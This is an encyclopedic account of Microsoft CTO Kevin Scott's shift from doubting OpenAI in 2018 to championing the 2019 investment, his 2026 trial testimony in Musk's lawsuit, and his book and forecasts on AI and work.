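# Kevin Scott, Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI, and his views on AI

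## Background: Microsoft, OpenAI and Scott's doubts in 2018

Kevin Scott is an American software engineer who became Microsoft's chief technology officer in January 2017. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, the artificial intelligence lab that released ChatGPT in 2022, and Scott was one of the deal's main advocates inside Microsoft. The company's commitments to OpenAI eventually reached $13 billion. But in January 2018, when OpenAI was asking for much less, Scott saw little reason to provide the money.

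Scott came to the job from engineering roles in advertising and social media. In *Microsoft's Tech Chief Talks Artificial Intelligence, Mixed Reality, and Sod Farming*, Vanian (2019) quotes him describing himself as "a poor kid from rural central Virginia", a background he was then turning into a book. At Google he oversaw mobile advertising engineering, including the integration of AdMob, which Google had bought for $750 million, according to Stanford HAI's profile *Kevin Scott*. He then spent six years at LinkedIn, the professional network that Microsoft bought in 2016 for $26 billion. His last post there was senior vice president of engineering and operations, according to Microsoft's (2017) announcement of his appointment as chief technology officer. One of his first tasks in the new job was to inventory the technologies used across Microsoft's divisions. According to Vanian, Microsoft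 had missed the shift to smartphones, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also wanted Scott to make sure that nothing like that happened again. Scott still held the post in May 2026, when he testified about OpenAI in federal court, according to the Daily Journal's *Microsoft CTO testifies as OpenAI defense rests in Musk lawsuit* (2026).

### OpenAI and its early use of Azure

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as its co-chairs. Its stated purpose was to bring about artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity. AGI means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In 2018 nobody had built one, and serious engineers disagreed about whether anyone was close.

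OpenAI's need for computing power explains most of the events described here. Its systems were neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. Training a network means running it repeatedly on examples or practice games and adjusting the parameters each time to improve the results. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is called the training compute. Researchers do the arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many operations at once. Few labs own enough GPUs, so they rent them. Microsoft rents out computing power through its cloud business, Azure, which was then trying to catch up with the larger Amazon Web Services. OpenAI later became famous for large language models, neural networks that are trained on large amounts of text to predict words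 and can then answer questions, write and code. In 2017, however, the work it was pitching to Microsoft involved video games.

Amazon supplied OpenAI's computing before Microsoft did. Hours after OpenAI announced its founding, Nadella, who had seen Amazon's cloud among the donors, wrote to his staff, "Did we get called to participate?" GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the later lawsuit, found the terms of Amazon's arrangement in a Microsoft slide deck from August 2016. OpenAI was getting $50 million of computing for $10 million. The contract was about to come up for renewal, and Microsoft wanted OpenAI as a customer, as much for reputation as for revenue. According to the deck, it hoped for a "halo effect" around Azure's new GPU service and an audience of developers and startups. Altman soon told Musk that he had negotiated a compute donation from Microsoft of $50 million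 over three years. Musk approved, and Microsoft and OpenAI announced the partnership in November 2016.

OpenAI paid $0.24 per GPU hour for Azure, against a list price of $1.15, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. The lab was to pay $10 million for $60 million of services, which matches Altman's figure if the unpaid $50 million is counted as the gift. Microsoft had projected a loss of $15 million over three years, but the Azure executive Brett Tanzer told colleagues that OpenAI was on course to use up the whole allotment in half that time.

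In August 2017, a program OpenAI had trained to play Dota 2, a competitive video game, beat a professional player one against one, and Nadella sent congratulations. A few weeks later Altman replied with a request for more Azure. He proposed taking on the full game, five players against five, which he thought would need about $300 million of Azure at list prices. OpenAI could pay for some of that, he wrote, "but not that much."

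Jason Zander, who ran Azure, was open to losing a little money on the publicity. He had the numbers checked and reported that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million, which made it a "non-starter". Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* quotes him telling Nadella that, to justify the cost, the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million of new revenue that Microsoft could not get more cheaply some other way. Altman then proposed a smaller deal in which OpenAI would share its technology with Xbox, Microsoft's games division, in exchange for more sponsorship of the Dota research. According to PC Gamer, the Xbox team liked the idea but would not cover the additional $35 million to $50 million in credits.

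### The January 2018 thread

The emails Microsoft's executives exchanged next are public because Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, with Microsoft as a further defendant, and the case put them in the court record. The executives had a spending decision to make and no reason to expect readers outside the company, so the emails are probably a better guide to Scott's opinion in 2018 than anything he has said about it since. However, Musk's side filed the exhibits that came out in January 2026, and GeekWire describes them as a partial record chosen to support his claims. Emails that would have softened the picture may exist. A fuller version of this thread, running from August 2017 to January 2018, came out during the trial that spring and included cost figures that had been blacked out in the January copy.

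On January 10, 2018, Nadella told the group that he could not see what Microsoft was learning from OpenAI. "Overall I can't tell what research they are doing", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026). Microsoft was renting hardware to the lab at a discount and getting nothing back for its own work. Yet Nadella had heard from Musk that OpenAI was near "some big AGI breakthroughs", and he thought it was pushing AI harder than any team inside Microsoft or any of its partners.

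Scott's answer had three parts, and they are worth keeping apart because they have aged differently.

He began with the science: "I'm highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI." Scott doubted that the breakthrough Musk was advertising would arrive soon, and it did not arrive in the next few years. He did not write that AGI was impossible or that OpenAI's researchers were weak.

Scott was also unsure what Microsoft would gain commercially from a further investment. In his view, the collaboration had so far brought it little branding or marketing benefit, and OpenAI was treating the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". He meant that OpenAI wanted chips by the hour, which any large cloud provider could supply, and that a supplier in that position learns nothing and is easy to replace. He considered several scenarios that might have changed his mind but thought none of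 them likely. He later took this back, writing to Nadella and Bill Gates in June 2019 that dismissing the game-playing work had been "a mistake", according to the text in Internal Tech Emails' *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2024).

The third part was about what might happen if Microsoft refused. Scott wrote that OpenAI could "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure as it left. He took that seriously because the lab was recruiting well and gaining credibility among AI researchers very quickly. He would have liked its goodwill, but he was not sure "that alone is worth what they're asking."

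Scott's colleagues mostly agreed with him. Harry Shum, who led AI research at Microsoft, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and had seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough in AGI. He agreed with Scott that the discount made no financial sense. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, disliked the direction of the work. He suspected that the Dota project came from "a need to show how AI can crush humans", in keeping with Musk's warnings about the technology. He had tried to interest OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman in systems that would extend human intellect instead. Horvitz wrote that Brockman was friendly but did not seem very interested.

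Zander came closest to seeing what was at stake. He shared Scott's fear of bad publicity, but his worst case was that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and then produce "some big new innovation" that a competitor would share. He argued that before walking away, Microsoft should convince itself that the lab would not create any valuable intellectual property. In the passages of his email that have been made public, Scott treats the loss of OpenAI mainly as a problem of reputation. Zander was asking what the research might be worth, a question Microsoft returned to a year later.

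Microsoft did not fund the expansion, and OpenAI took the Dota project to Google. Scott had worried about such a departure, but to a different rival.

### The email of March 7, 2018

Two months later OpenAI came back to Microsoft with a different proposal and described its plans for a commercial arm. Musk had left as co-chair in February, according to a timeline published by OpenAI. On March 7 Scott sent Nadella and others his thoughts, including two sentences that Musk's lawyers would quote eight years later. "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" he wrote. He added that he could not imagine, ideologically, that they had paid for an open effort to gather machine learning talent only for OpenAI to "build a closed, for-profit thing on its back".

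Musk gave OpenAI $38,191,066 between 2016 and 2020, according to trial documents reported in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. He alleged that OpenAI and Altman had taken this money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business that enriched its leaders. He accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust, meaning a breach of the duty to use donated money for the purpose for which the donors gave it. Scott's email matters to Musk's case because, on his reading, it proves that Microsoft knew more than a year before investing what OpenAI was doing to its donors, and went ahead although its own chief technology officer had pointed out the problem.

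Scott gave his account under oath on May 13, 2026, the last day of testimony. As GeekWire reported from the court's audio stream, he said he had been asking whether OpenAI had standing to pursue the plans it was pitching, not raising larger questions about its mission. Microsoft and OpenAI were both behind Google at the time, OpenAI had recently left Azure, and he worried that the talks would be "a big distraction". The donor he had in mind was Reid Hoffman, not Musk. Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was a friend of Scott's and sat on Microsoft's board.

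By Scott's account, he had dinner in Menlo Park later in 2018 with Altman and Craig Mundie, a retired Microsoft executive. He learned there that Hoffman, the donor he had wondered about, knew of the plans and was backing them by putting money into the new commercial entity and joining the nonprofit's board. Scott also heard that Altman was raising $500 million and leaving the startup incubator Y Combinator to run OpenAI full time. OpenAI had devised a legal form that Scott said he had never seen before, a capped-profit company, in which investors' returns were limited and the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI (2025), a court filing, dates the formation of that entity, OpenAI L.P., to September 19, 2018; the public announcement followed in March 2019.

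The explanation is plausible. Scott had worked at Hoffman's company for six years, and an executive about to spend months on a negotiation has good reason to ask whether the other side is free to make the deal. But it doesn't fit the whole email. Scott wrote of "donors", in the plural, and his remark about what they could have meant to fund concerns the purpose of their gifts, which is close to Musk's point. The two readings are compatible, since Scott may have been thinking of Hoffman and worrying about a distraction while also noticing that the plan seemed to depart from what the donors had paid for.

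Musk's lawyer challenged a weaker part of Scott's testimony, his claim that when he wrote the email he had no understanding of whether OpenAI was releasing its technology as open source, that is, for anyone to use. The lawyer produced an earlier email in which Horvitz told colleagues that OpenAI had "been sharing their work openly, per their basic tenet". Scott confirmed that he had received it. He may not have remembered it, and sharing research openly can mean publishing papers without releasing the code. But Scott himself had called OpenAI "an open effort" in March 2018, contrasting it with something closed, so he evidently had some idea of how the lab presented itself.

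The lawyer also asked whether Microsoft had checked, before investing, that the arrangement complied with the law on nonprofits. Scott said he didn't know, because other people had handled the legal work. Microsoft argued that it had relied on OpenAI's contractual assurances that the partnership would not violate any third party's rights. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, testified that the company's review had found "no conditions related to Elon Musk".

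On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline for suing, according to Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about timing and never reached the allegations themselves. The verdict therefore supports neither Scott's explanation of his email nor Musk's. Musk said the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult, since the date by which he should have sued was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence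 for its answer.

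## The June 2019 email, the board memo and Scott's part in the deal

By June 2019 Scott was arguing for the kind of deal he had doubted a year and a half earlier. He explained why in a June 12 email to Nadella and Bill Gates, which became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. Redactions cover most of its four pages. In the readable passages, Scott writes mainly about Microsoft's weakness in training AI models and does not ask anyone to invest in OpenAI.

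### The email of June 12, 2019

Scott started from the ambition that OpenAI shared with DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's two AI labs. He was interested in how much the labs had built because of "the scale of their ambition", as he calls it in the text that Internal Tech Emails took from the court exhibit. They had reworked data centers, chips, networks, compilers and programming tools, and such improvements stay useful after the project that prompted them ends.

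He had overlooked this while the labs were competing at games. Their game-playing programs used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and Scott had regarded the results as stunts. Then the labs used the same infrastructure for language models, which Microsoft "couldn't easily replicate". He began comparing Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's, and what he found made him "very, very worried". He had changed his mind about the value of the engineering. In January 2018 he had also doubted that AGI was near, and he does not take that back in the released text.

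His main evidence was BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter language model from Google in 2018. Google had published the design, but Microsoft still needed about six months to train a copy because, Scott wrote, "our infrastructure wasn't up to the task". A shortage of ideas could not explain the delay, which makes BERT-large a good test of engineering. He added that Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, which in his view gave it a year's lead to put BERT into its products and move on to larger models.

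Scott thought the effects were already showing. Microsoft tracked how well rival products answered questions, and Google Search had just risen by 10 percentage points on one measure, which he attributed to "BERT-like models". He also found Gmail's auto-complete "scarily good", especially on phones. The search figure is stronger evidence than his impression of Gmail because Microsoft had measured it, although Scott was inferring the cause from outside Google.

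Scott then made a much larger claim, that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale" (ML is machine learning). A one-year delay on one model does not establish that. In the unredacted text, he wrote that Microsoft had very smart people in its Bing, vision and speech groups, but that the core deep learning teams within those groups were very small and their ambitions had been constrained. Even with more resources, they would need time to learn how to work at a larger scale. Google was still moving ahead, so the gap could widen while Microsoft caught up with a model from 2018. These points make a lag of more than a year believable, but they aren't enough to calculate its length. If Scott had figures for that, they are probably in the redacted passages.

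### The request to the board

That same month Scott and Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, asked the board to approve a $1 billion investment. Their confidential memo later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, and GeekWire described its contents. Scott again compared Microsoft with Google, which had used its own training infrastructure to pull ahead while Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. In an appendix he wrote that without OpenAI, Microsoft faced "gaps in experience and talent" that would make building its own program slow and risky.

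A key part of the case was what Scott called a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer whose model training is large enough to show what a cloud provider must build next. GeekWire only outlines this argument, but the missing steps are easy to infer.

Many cloud customers rent machines for jobs that can be split into separate pieces, so if one machine fails, the others carry on. But when thousands of GPUs train a large model together, they must keep exchanging results, and one slow connection or faulty machine can hold up all the rest. Engineers can plan for some of these problems, but they discover many only when somebody runs a job of that size. A provider with no such customer doesn't know which parts of its system are too weak, and may well spend money improving the wrong ones.

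Google had customers of this kind in-house, in Google Brain and DeepMind. Microsoft's deep learning teams were too small to fill that role. OpenAI wanted to train bigger models than those teams did, so Azure's engineers would learn what to build by hosting it. Microsoft could then use the improved system for its own products and rent it to other customers.

In January 2018 Scott had complained that OpenAI wanted little from Microsoft except GPUs. By 2019 its demand for GPUs was a main attraction. The terms had also improved. Fortune (2019) reported when the deal was announced that OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure, the two companies would develop supercomputing technology together, and Microsoft would be the preferred partner for turning OpenAI's work into products. Microsoft also got exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial license to its technology.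 Because Microsoft would help design the machines and could use what they produced, it was in a much better position than if it had only rented out chips by the hour.

Microsoft may have limited its initial investment to put pressure on OpenAI. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers say that Microsoft's board first approved $2 billion. They say Microsoft then initially invested only half of that, hoping that a smaller sum would "press OpenAI to commercialize". GeekWire reports that the deal included an option for a second billion, which may be the rest of the $2 billion the board approved.

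### What Gates and Hood objected to

The workload argument shows that Microsoft needed somebody to train very large models on Azure, but Microsoft could have done this itself. Gates took this view. According to Nadella's deposition, which GeekWire reviewed, Gates was clear about "wanting us to just do our own". *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Nadella also recalled Gates telling him, "you're going to burn this billion dollars". Heath quotes a draft chapter of a book that Nadella was co-writing in 2023, which also describes Gates as a skeptic about large language models. All three accounts come from Nadella, who won the argument, and Gates might put his own case more strongly.

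Scott's answer was that Microsoft lacked the people and the experience, and that acquiring them would take too long. He was probably right about the time, but the deal also made it harder for Microsoft to build up the small teams he had worried about, because some of the computing that might have helped them grow went to OpenAI. Nadella testified in May 2026 that the investment was a "one-way door", a decision that is very hard to reverse. According to GeekWire, he said that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself, and had to divert scarce computing from its own AI groups. He also described the deal as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", which he had tried to limit by securing access to the intellectual property and making sure Microsoft kept building its own knowledge.

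Hood had put her name to the request, but she had a different objection. She doubted the cap on profits, which was supposed to keep OpenAI's commercial arm in the service of the nonprofit. On July 14, eight days before the announcement, she wrote to Nadella, Scott and others that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies" and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Musk's lawyers put the cap at 2,000% of Microsoft's $1 billion investment, or $20 billion. Their filing also mentions a cap of $500 billion, but that seems to be a limit on the combined returns of all OpenAI's investors. Hood's comparison fits the smaller figure better, since only a handful of companies were worth $500 billion in 2019.

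She did not think this was a reason to stay out. She noted that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it Azure services than from any capped return. Musk's lawyers used her email to argue that the cap was mostly for show. The email supports that argument to the extent that Microsoft's finance chief, who knew the size of the cap, did not expect it to restrain the company much.

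### Whether the email led to the investment

When Scott's email came out in 2024, reporters gave it a large role in the deal. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, wrote that the exchange "would ultimately kick-start" Microsoft's AI investment. Ars Technica's *Email reveals Microsoft's rushed decision to invest in OpenAI* (2024) described a "rude awakening" for Nadella and Gates, and a warning that Microsoft might never catch up without investing in OpenAI. The timing makes the email look important, because Microsoft announced the deal on July 22, forty days after it was sent.

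The email fits that account badly. Its subject line was "Re: Thoughts on OpenAI", so Scott was replying in an existing conversation. Nadella responded the same day, copying Hood, and called it a very good email that explained "why I want us to do this". His wording suggests he already wanted the deal and expected Hood to know what "this" was. The warning that Microsoft might never catch up without OpenAI does not appear in the released text.

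Other documents show that the deal had been taking shape for months. Scott learned about the capped-profit company at a dinner with Altman in 2018. Musk's lawyers say that in November of that year Scott told Nadella the new structure offered "a commercial vehicle for monetizing" OpenAI's intellectual property. In April 2019 Altman texted Musk to ask if he had time to talk about Microsoft's investment, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 already set out Microsoft's approval rights over "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change in the company's structure. Because Microsoft was to supply 85% of the limited partners' capital, these rights amounted to a veto. The companies are unlikely to have settled these terms within a few days of the email.

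Scott testified that after the dinner Microsoft still had a great deal of technical, financial, legal and governance checking to do. His testimony is also evidence against a rushed decision, but it is weaker than Altman's text to Musk, which does not depend on anyone's memory. Local News Matters reported that Microsoft called Scott as a witness to support its defense that it had investigated carefully before investing, so he had a reason to stress how thorough the company had been.

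So the email did not start the deal, though it may have helped to finish it. It gave Nadella a technical explanation to pass to Hood, and it also went to Gates, who needed the most persuading. Nadella wrote that it explained why "we will then ensure our infra folks execute", so he may also have meant to use it with the infrastructure engineers who would have to build what OpenAI needed. Scott may already have persuaded Nadella in person. The BERT-large project alone took about six months, and Scott's worry had probably been growing for some time before he wrote it down.

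### Who drove the deal

Nadella's deposition is the most direct account of the decision. He said that he and Scott drove it after concluding that OpenAI's work on large language models and transformers (the type of neural network behind both BERT and OpenAI's GPT models) was more promising than the other approaches of the time. This reason is separate from the need for a frontier workload, which any lab that needed enough computing power could have supplied. Nadella gave this account after ChatGPT had succeeded, and hindsight may have made it more clear-cut. In the released part of the June email, Scott praises OpenAI's ambition and infrastructure but does not compare its research direction with anyone else's.

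Altman has given Scott even more of the credit. In 2023, according to TIME, he said that Scott had been "most of the reason" OpenAI wanted Microsoft as a partner from the start. Taken literally, this can't be right, because the two organizations announced their first partnership in November 2016, before Scott became chief technology officer. It was also a public compliment to an executive whose company had just invested another $10 billion. In a private exchange with colleagues in October 2022, Altman wrote that Reid Hoffman had been "instrumental to getting the first MSFT deal done". That remark wasn't neutral either, because Altman was listing points in Hoffman's favor at a time when people inside OpenAI were criticizing Hoffman for founding a competing lab.

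Albergotti (2023), in *The man who put Microsoft in the AI lead*, also credits Scott with having "spearheaded" the investment and notes that Altman said Scott sold him on the deal. If so, Scott made the case to both sides, telling Microsoft's board why it needed OpenAI and Altman why OpenAI should choose Microsoft.

These accounts are compatible. Scott was the main technical advocate, and Hoffman, who had ties to both sides, probably helped bring them together. Nadella made the decision, subject to the board's approval. He has said that it "was not that hard to convince anyone that this is an important area", but given what he says about Gates, he must mean AI in general. Investing in OpenAI did need an advocate, so Scott's change of mind mattered. If he had still held his opinions of January 2018, he could have made the deal very hard to get past the board.

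### The first supercomputer and GPT-3

According to GeekWire's report on Scott's testimony, Microsoft and OpenAI had built their first AI supercomputer together within six months of the deal, and OpenAI used it to train the language model that became GPT-3. Albergotti writes that Microsoft built a machine with 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 GPUs under Scott's direction.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 515 times as many as BERT-large, which Microsoft had taken about six months to get trained, as of 2019. The comparison is rough, because parameters are only one part of what makes training difficult, and OpenAI's researchers designed and trained GPT-3. It is still good evidence that Microsoft had fixed the infrastructure problem Scott described in his email, but much weaker evidence about whether it had fixed the other problem, the small size of its own deep learning teams.

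The result was also less certain than it looks now. Scott told Albergotti that progress sometimes seemed to slow or stop while OpenAI's models were training, and that some people thought the project was technically flawed or "a dumb allocation of capital". He said having lived through such cycles before helped him keep going. Nobody had yet shown that transformers would keep improving at that size, so the doubts were reasonable.

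Hood's forecast about where the money would come from has proved fairly accurate. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services, more than twelve times the $20 billion cap that the original terms placed on Microsoft's return. That commitment is not yet revenue, however, and serving OpenAI is expensive. Michael Wetter, the Microsoft corporate development executive, testified that Microsoft's total spending connected with OpenAI would pass $100 billion by June 2026. Hood could not have foreseen that the restructuring would remove the caps and leave Microsoft with a stake of about 27%, worth about $135 billion.

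### Scott's influence after the deal

Scott remained one of OpenAI's main contacts at Microsoft. In 2022, according to notes by Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, Altman told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted $100 million in revenue before Microsoft would invest up to $10 billion more. Murati was recording Altman's account, so Scott's own words may have been softer.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, Murati warned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. Two days later Scott wrote an account for Microsoft's leadership. Its opening, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026), traces the dismissal to growing conflict between Altman and Ilya Sutskever, a board member who also worked under Altman. On November 21 Altman asked Microsoft's executives about possible new directors. GeekWire reported from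 the unredacted messages that Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, and proposed his own list, which included Jeff Weiner, the former chief executive of LinkedIn. Musk's lawyers presented the thread as proof of Microsoft's hold over a nonprofit, even though Microsoft had no seat on its board. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's board could have ignored the advice. The board largely ignored Scott's advice, since none of the people on his list was a director in May 2026.

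## What "Reprogramming the American Dream" argues about AI, work and rural America

Scott was writing a book about AI the same year he argued for the OpenAI investment. *Reprogramming the American Dream*, which he wrote with Greg Shaw, came out on April 7, 2020. J. D. Vance, the future vice president, then best known for his memoir *Hillbilly Elegy*, wrote the foreword. In the May 2023 No Priors podcast episode *Going Full Send on AI and the (Positive) Impact of AI*, Scott recalled that when the book came out, bookstores had closed for the pandemic and Amazon was delivering only essential packages.

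Scott grew up in Gladys, a small town in Virginia, and he wanted to know whether AI could benefit places like it or would only eliminate more jobs.

### Abundance and small firms

Scott thinks Americans hear one of two stories about AI, depending on their jobs. Low- and middle-skill workers hear "a grim tale of steadily increasing job destruction", according to a passage in Kirkus Reviews, while professionals hear "an idyllic tale of enhanced productivity and convenience". He considers both incomplete. He accepts that AI will destroy jobs, and Microsoft's publicity page for the book says AI will "radically disrupt" employment for generations. But he thinks the outcome for workers depends heavily on who gets to use the tools and what governments pay for.

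Scott writes that many public problems look zero-sum because the country has a fixed amount to spend on them and fights over who gets it. AI could create "a new type of abundance" and break the "zero-sum gridlock", according to passages quoted in Wolf's review, *Reprogramming the American Dream*. For instance, if software could read routine X-rays, a health system could treat more people without taking care away from anyone else.

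Scott expects this of AI because he sees it as a platform technology, one that people use in many ways and build other technologies on. In the book he illustrates the idea with his great-grandmother, who lived from 1898 to 1997 and saw electricity, refrigeration and television arrive. Such technologies can also improve themselves. He told VEDP, Virginia's economic development agency, that electricity made computers possible and that engineers now use computers to design better power plants. AI similarly improves with use, because use produces data. This makes his hopes for small towns harder to realize, however, because the companies that collect the most data are the ones that already have the most users.

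Scott argues that AI tools are getting easier to use. His first machine learning project at Google took six months of coding, after he had read a stack of research papers and textbooks. He said in Microsoft's *A conversation with Kevin Scott, author of "Reprogramming the American Dream"* that by 2020 a motivated high school student could do the same project "in maybe a weekend". He expected AI to make programming more like teaching, which everyone already knows how to do.

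A small firm could then compete by making one specialized product very well. Scott's model is Germany's Mittelstand, the small and medium-sized manufacturers that use automation to lead narrow markets (Mullin, 2020, *Local Boy Makes Code*). He wants firms to use AI to extend what their employees can do. He thinks companies that use it only to cut staff are shortsighted, because no business thrives for long "by just optimizing its costs". He also expects AI to create work directly, since people have to design the systems, train them and run the infrastructure.

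### What the cases can support

Gladys, where Scott grew up, depended on tobacco, textiles and furniture, and all three industries declined. He left, though he writes that he "tried over and over again not to". The book ends with a conversation with Hunter Bass, a school friend's son who studied computer engineering and found a job he loves in Lynchburg, the nearest big town. In rural Iowa, a company opened an office to train young software engineers, and residents approved a $35 million bond for a new high school and a community college that would run a career academy together. On farms, AI systems can work out how much water, fertilizer and pesticide to apply. The manager of a lumber company told Scott that robots would prolong his employees' careers by helping them with a "rough and dirty job".

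These cases show that some people outside the big cities have found ways to benefit, but not how often that happens, because Scott chose examples that had gone well or looked promising. The Iowa bond is evidence that residents thought the training was worth paying for, but the academy's graduates still had to find jobs. The lumber manager was predicting how robots would help his workers, and a manager has reasons to be optimistic. The book also contains some of the best evidence on the other side. According to Kirkus Reviews, Scott describes how efforts to bring in high-tech jobs failed because local people lacked the education to qualify.

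In interviews about the book, Scott also cited Microsoft's data center in Boydton, Virginia, which employs hundreds of people, as an example. Citing the economist Enrico Moretti, he said each engineering job there would probably create three to five others nearby. But Moretti's estimates come from metropolitan areas, and employees in a town as small as Boydton probably spend much of their pay elsewhere. Boydton is also hours from Gladys, according to Scott.

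### Policies and reviewers

Scott first asks for broadband, since a business can't use cloud software without a good connection. He also wants schools to teach computer science and machine learning from middle school on, and governments to offer incentives for investors to look beyond the coasts. He supports a strong safety net but warns against minimum wage laws and taxes on robots. His most ambitious proposal is an "AI Apollo program", in which the country would spend some percentage of GDP on a single hard goal. At a Computer History Museum event on April 27, 2020, he suggested that the goal be high-quality health care for everyone at almost no cost (Hackford, 2020, *Keeping the Dream Alive*). He hoped the work would also create new industries, as the moon program had in aerospace.

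Some of these policies would help Microsoft, which sells cloud services and had its own rural broadband program. That doesn't make them bad policies, since rural businesses need broadband no matter whose software they buy.

Reviewers disagreed about how much Scott was asking of government. Wolf, a researcher at IBM, thought policy had "a starring role" and welcomed that from a technology executive. Kirkus Reviews found that, apart from generous tax breaks, he mostly relied on entrepreneurs and local action. Cudd (2020) writes in *From Rural America to Silicon Valley* that Scott wants government to play a major part in making AI accessible but gives too little detail about what it would do. This may explain the disagreement, since Scott often appeals to government but offers little in the way of a program with a budget.

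A 2019 Publishers Weekly review of *Reprogramming the American Dream* called Scott's vision "hopeful but not wholly convincing". The reviewer accepted that broadband and tax incentives could help AI-using manufacturers grow in the heartland, but was less persuaded that displaced workers could retrain for AI-related jobs. The review concludes that Scott is optimistic but never clearly argues how to save American jobs on a large scale.

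This objection seems right, and Scott only partly answers it in the book. He concedes that AI "isn't a miracle" and can't solve such large problems by itself, so he isn't promising that the Iowa story will repeat itself everywhere. But the objection was about numbers, and to answer it he would have needed to estimate how many displaced workers could retrain, at what cost, and how many jobs would be available to them.

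### AGI, computing power and harm

The book is mostly about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one well-defined task. Mullin writes that Scott "tips his hat" to the fear of Stephen Hawking and others that AI could threaten humanity's existence, then returns to industrial uses. Pattis Blog's *AI's Promise* notes that Scott does not discuss whether or when AI might surpass human intelligence. He is most concerned about economic harm. He compares AI to the steam engine, which first enriched people with capital or expertise and disrupted work for a long time before it became a tool for everyone. He also calls for a code of ethics for the AI industry, like those in law and medicine.

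In his argument, Scott discusses computing power mainly as something that cloud services have made cheap enough for outsiders to use. The reviewers do not mention the worry he expressed in his June 2019 email, that Microsoft couldn't train models on Google's scale. At the April 2020 event, a month before GPT-3 came out, he said that large models, once prohibitively expensive, could now be available for other people to build on. According to Hackford, Scott also thought there had been little progress on common sense reasoning or AGI.

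### Jobs and programming after ChatGPT

When asked in May 2023 what he would change in the book, Scott said he was a little surprised by how much of it still seemed true. He had lowered his time estimate for the old Google project from a weekend to four hours. He would have added more about opportunities, such as giving every student a personal tutor.

His career advice had changed more. The grim story of 2020 was about manual and mid-level workers, but on No Priors he recommended surgery, nursing, electrical work and machining. He argued that AI was improving exponentially at cognitive work and that robotics was not. He also thought creative work would last, because people care about other people and don't want to watch computers play each other at chess or forklifts compete at lifting weights. That is a good argument about sports and entertainment, but it is much less reassuring for accountants,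 whose clients mainly want correct accounts.

Programming was the obvious test because it is cognitive work and AI was already good at it. In *Microsoft CTO on Where Value Accrues in an AI World*, a 20VC podcast episode released on March 31, 2025, Scott predicted that AI would generate 95% of code by 2030. He did not expect this to end software engineering. TechSpot quoted him as saying that "authorship is still going to be human", with programmers working at a higher level of abstraction.

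The first part of the forecast has nearly come true at one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it.) By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90% of them as AI's work. A share of pull requests isn't quite a share of code, and the firm was unusually favorable to AI tools because it put no limit on their use. Even so, 95% by 2030 now looks like a cautious forecast for companies of this kind.

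AI may not account for the whole doubling. He et al. compared developers' output with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two other methods gave smaller, statistically uncertain estimates, which the researchers think are too low.

It is harder to tell whether humans were still the authors. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers may still have directed the AI closely before submitting its work, but the study did not measure this. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but that figure would not capture slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain.

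### From more code to more software

More code is useful only if it becomes software that somebody wants. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing platform, and used Microsoft's internal records to see when each adopted AI tools. Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, recorded 180% more code changes, but they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases.

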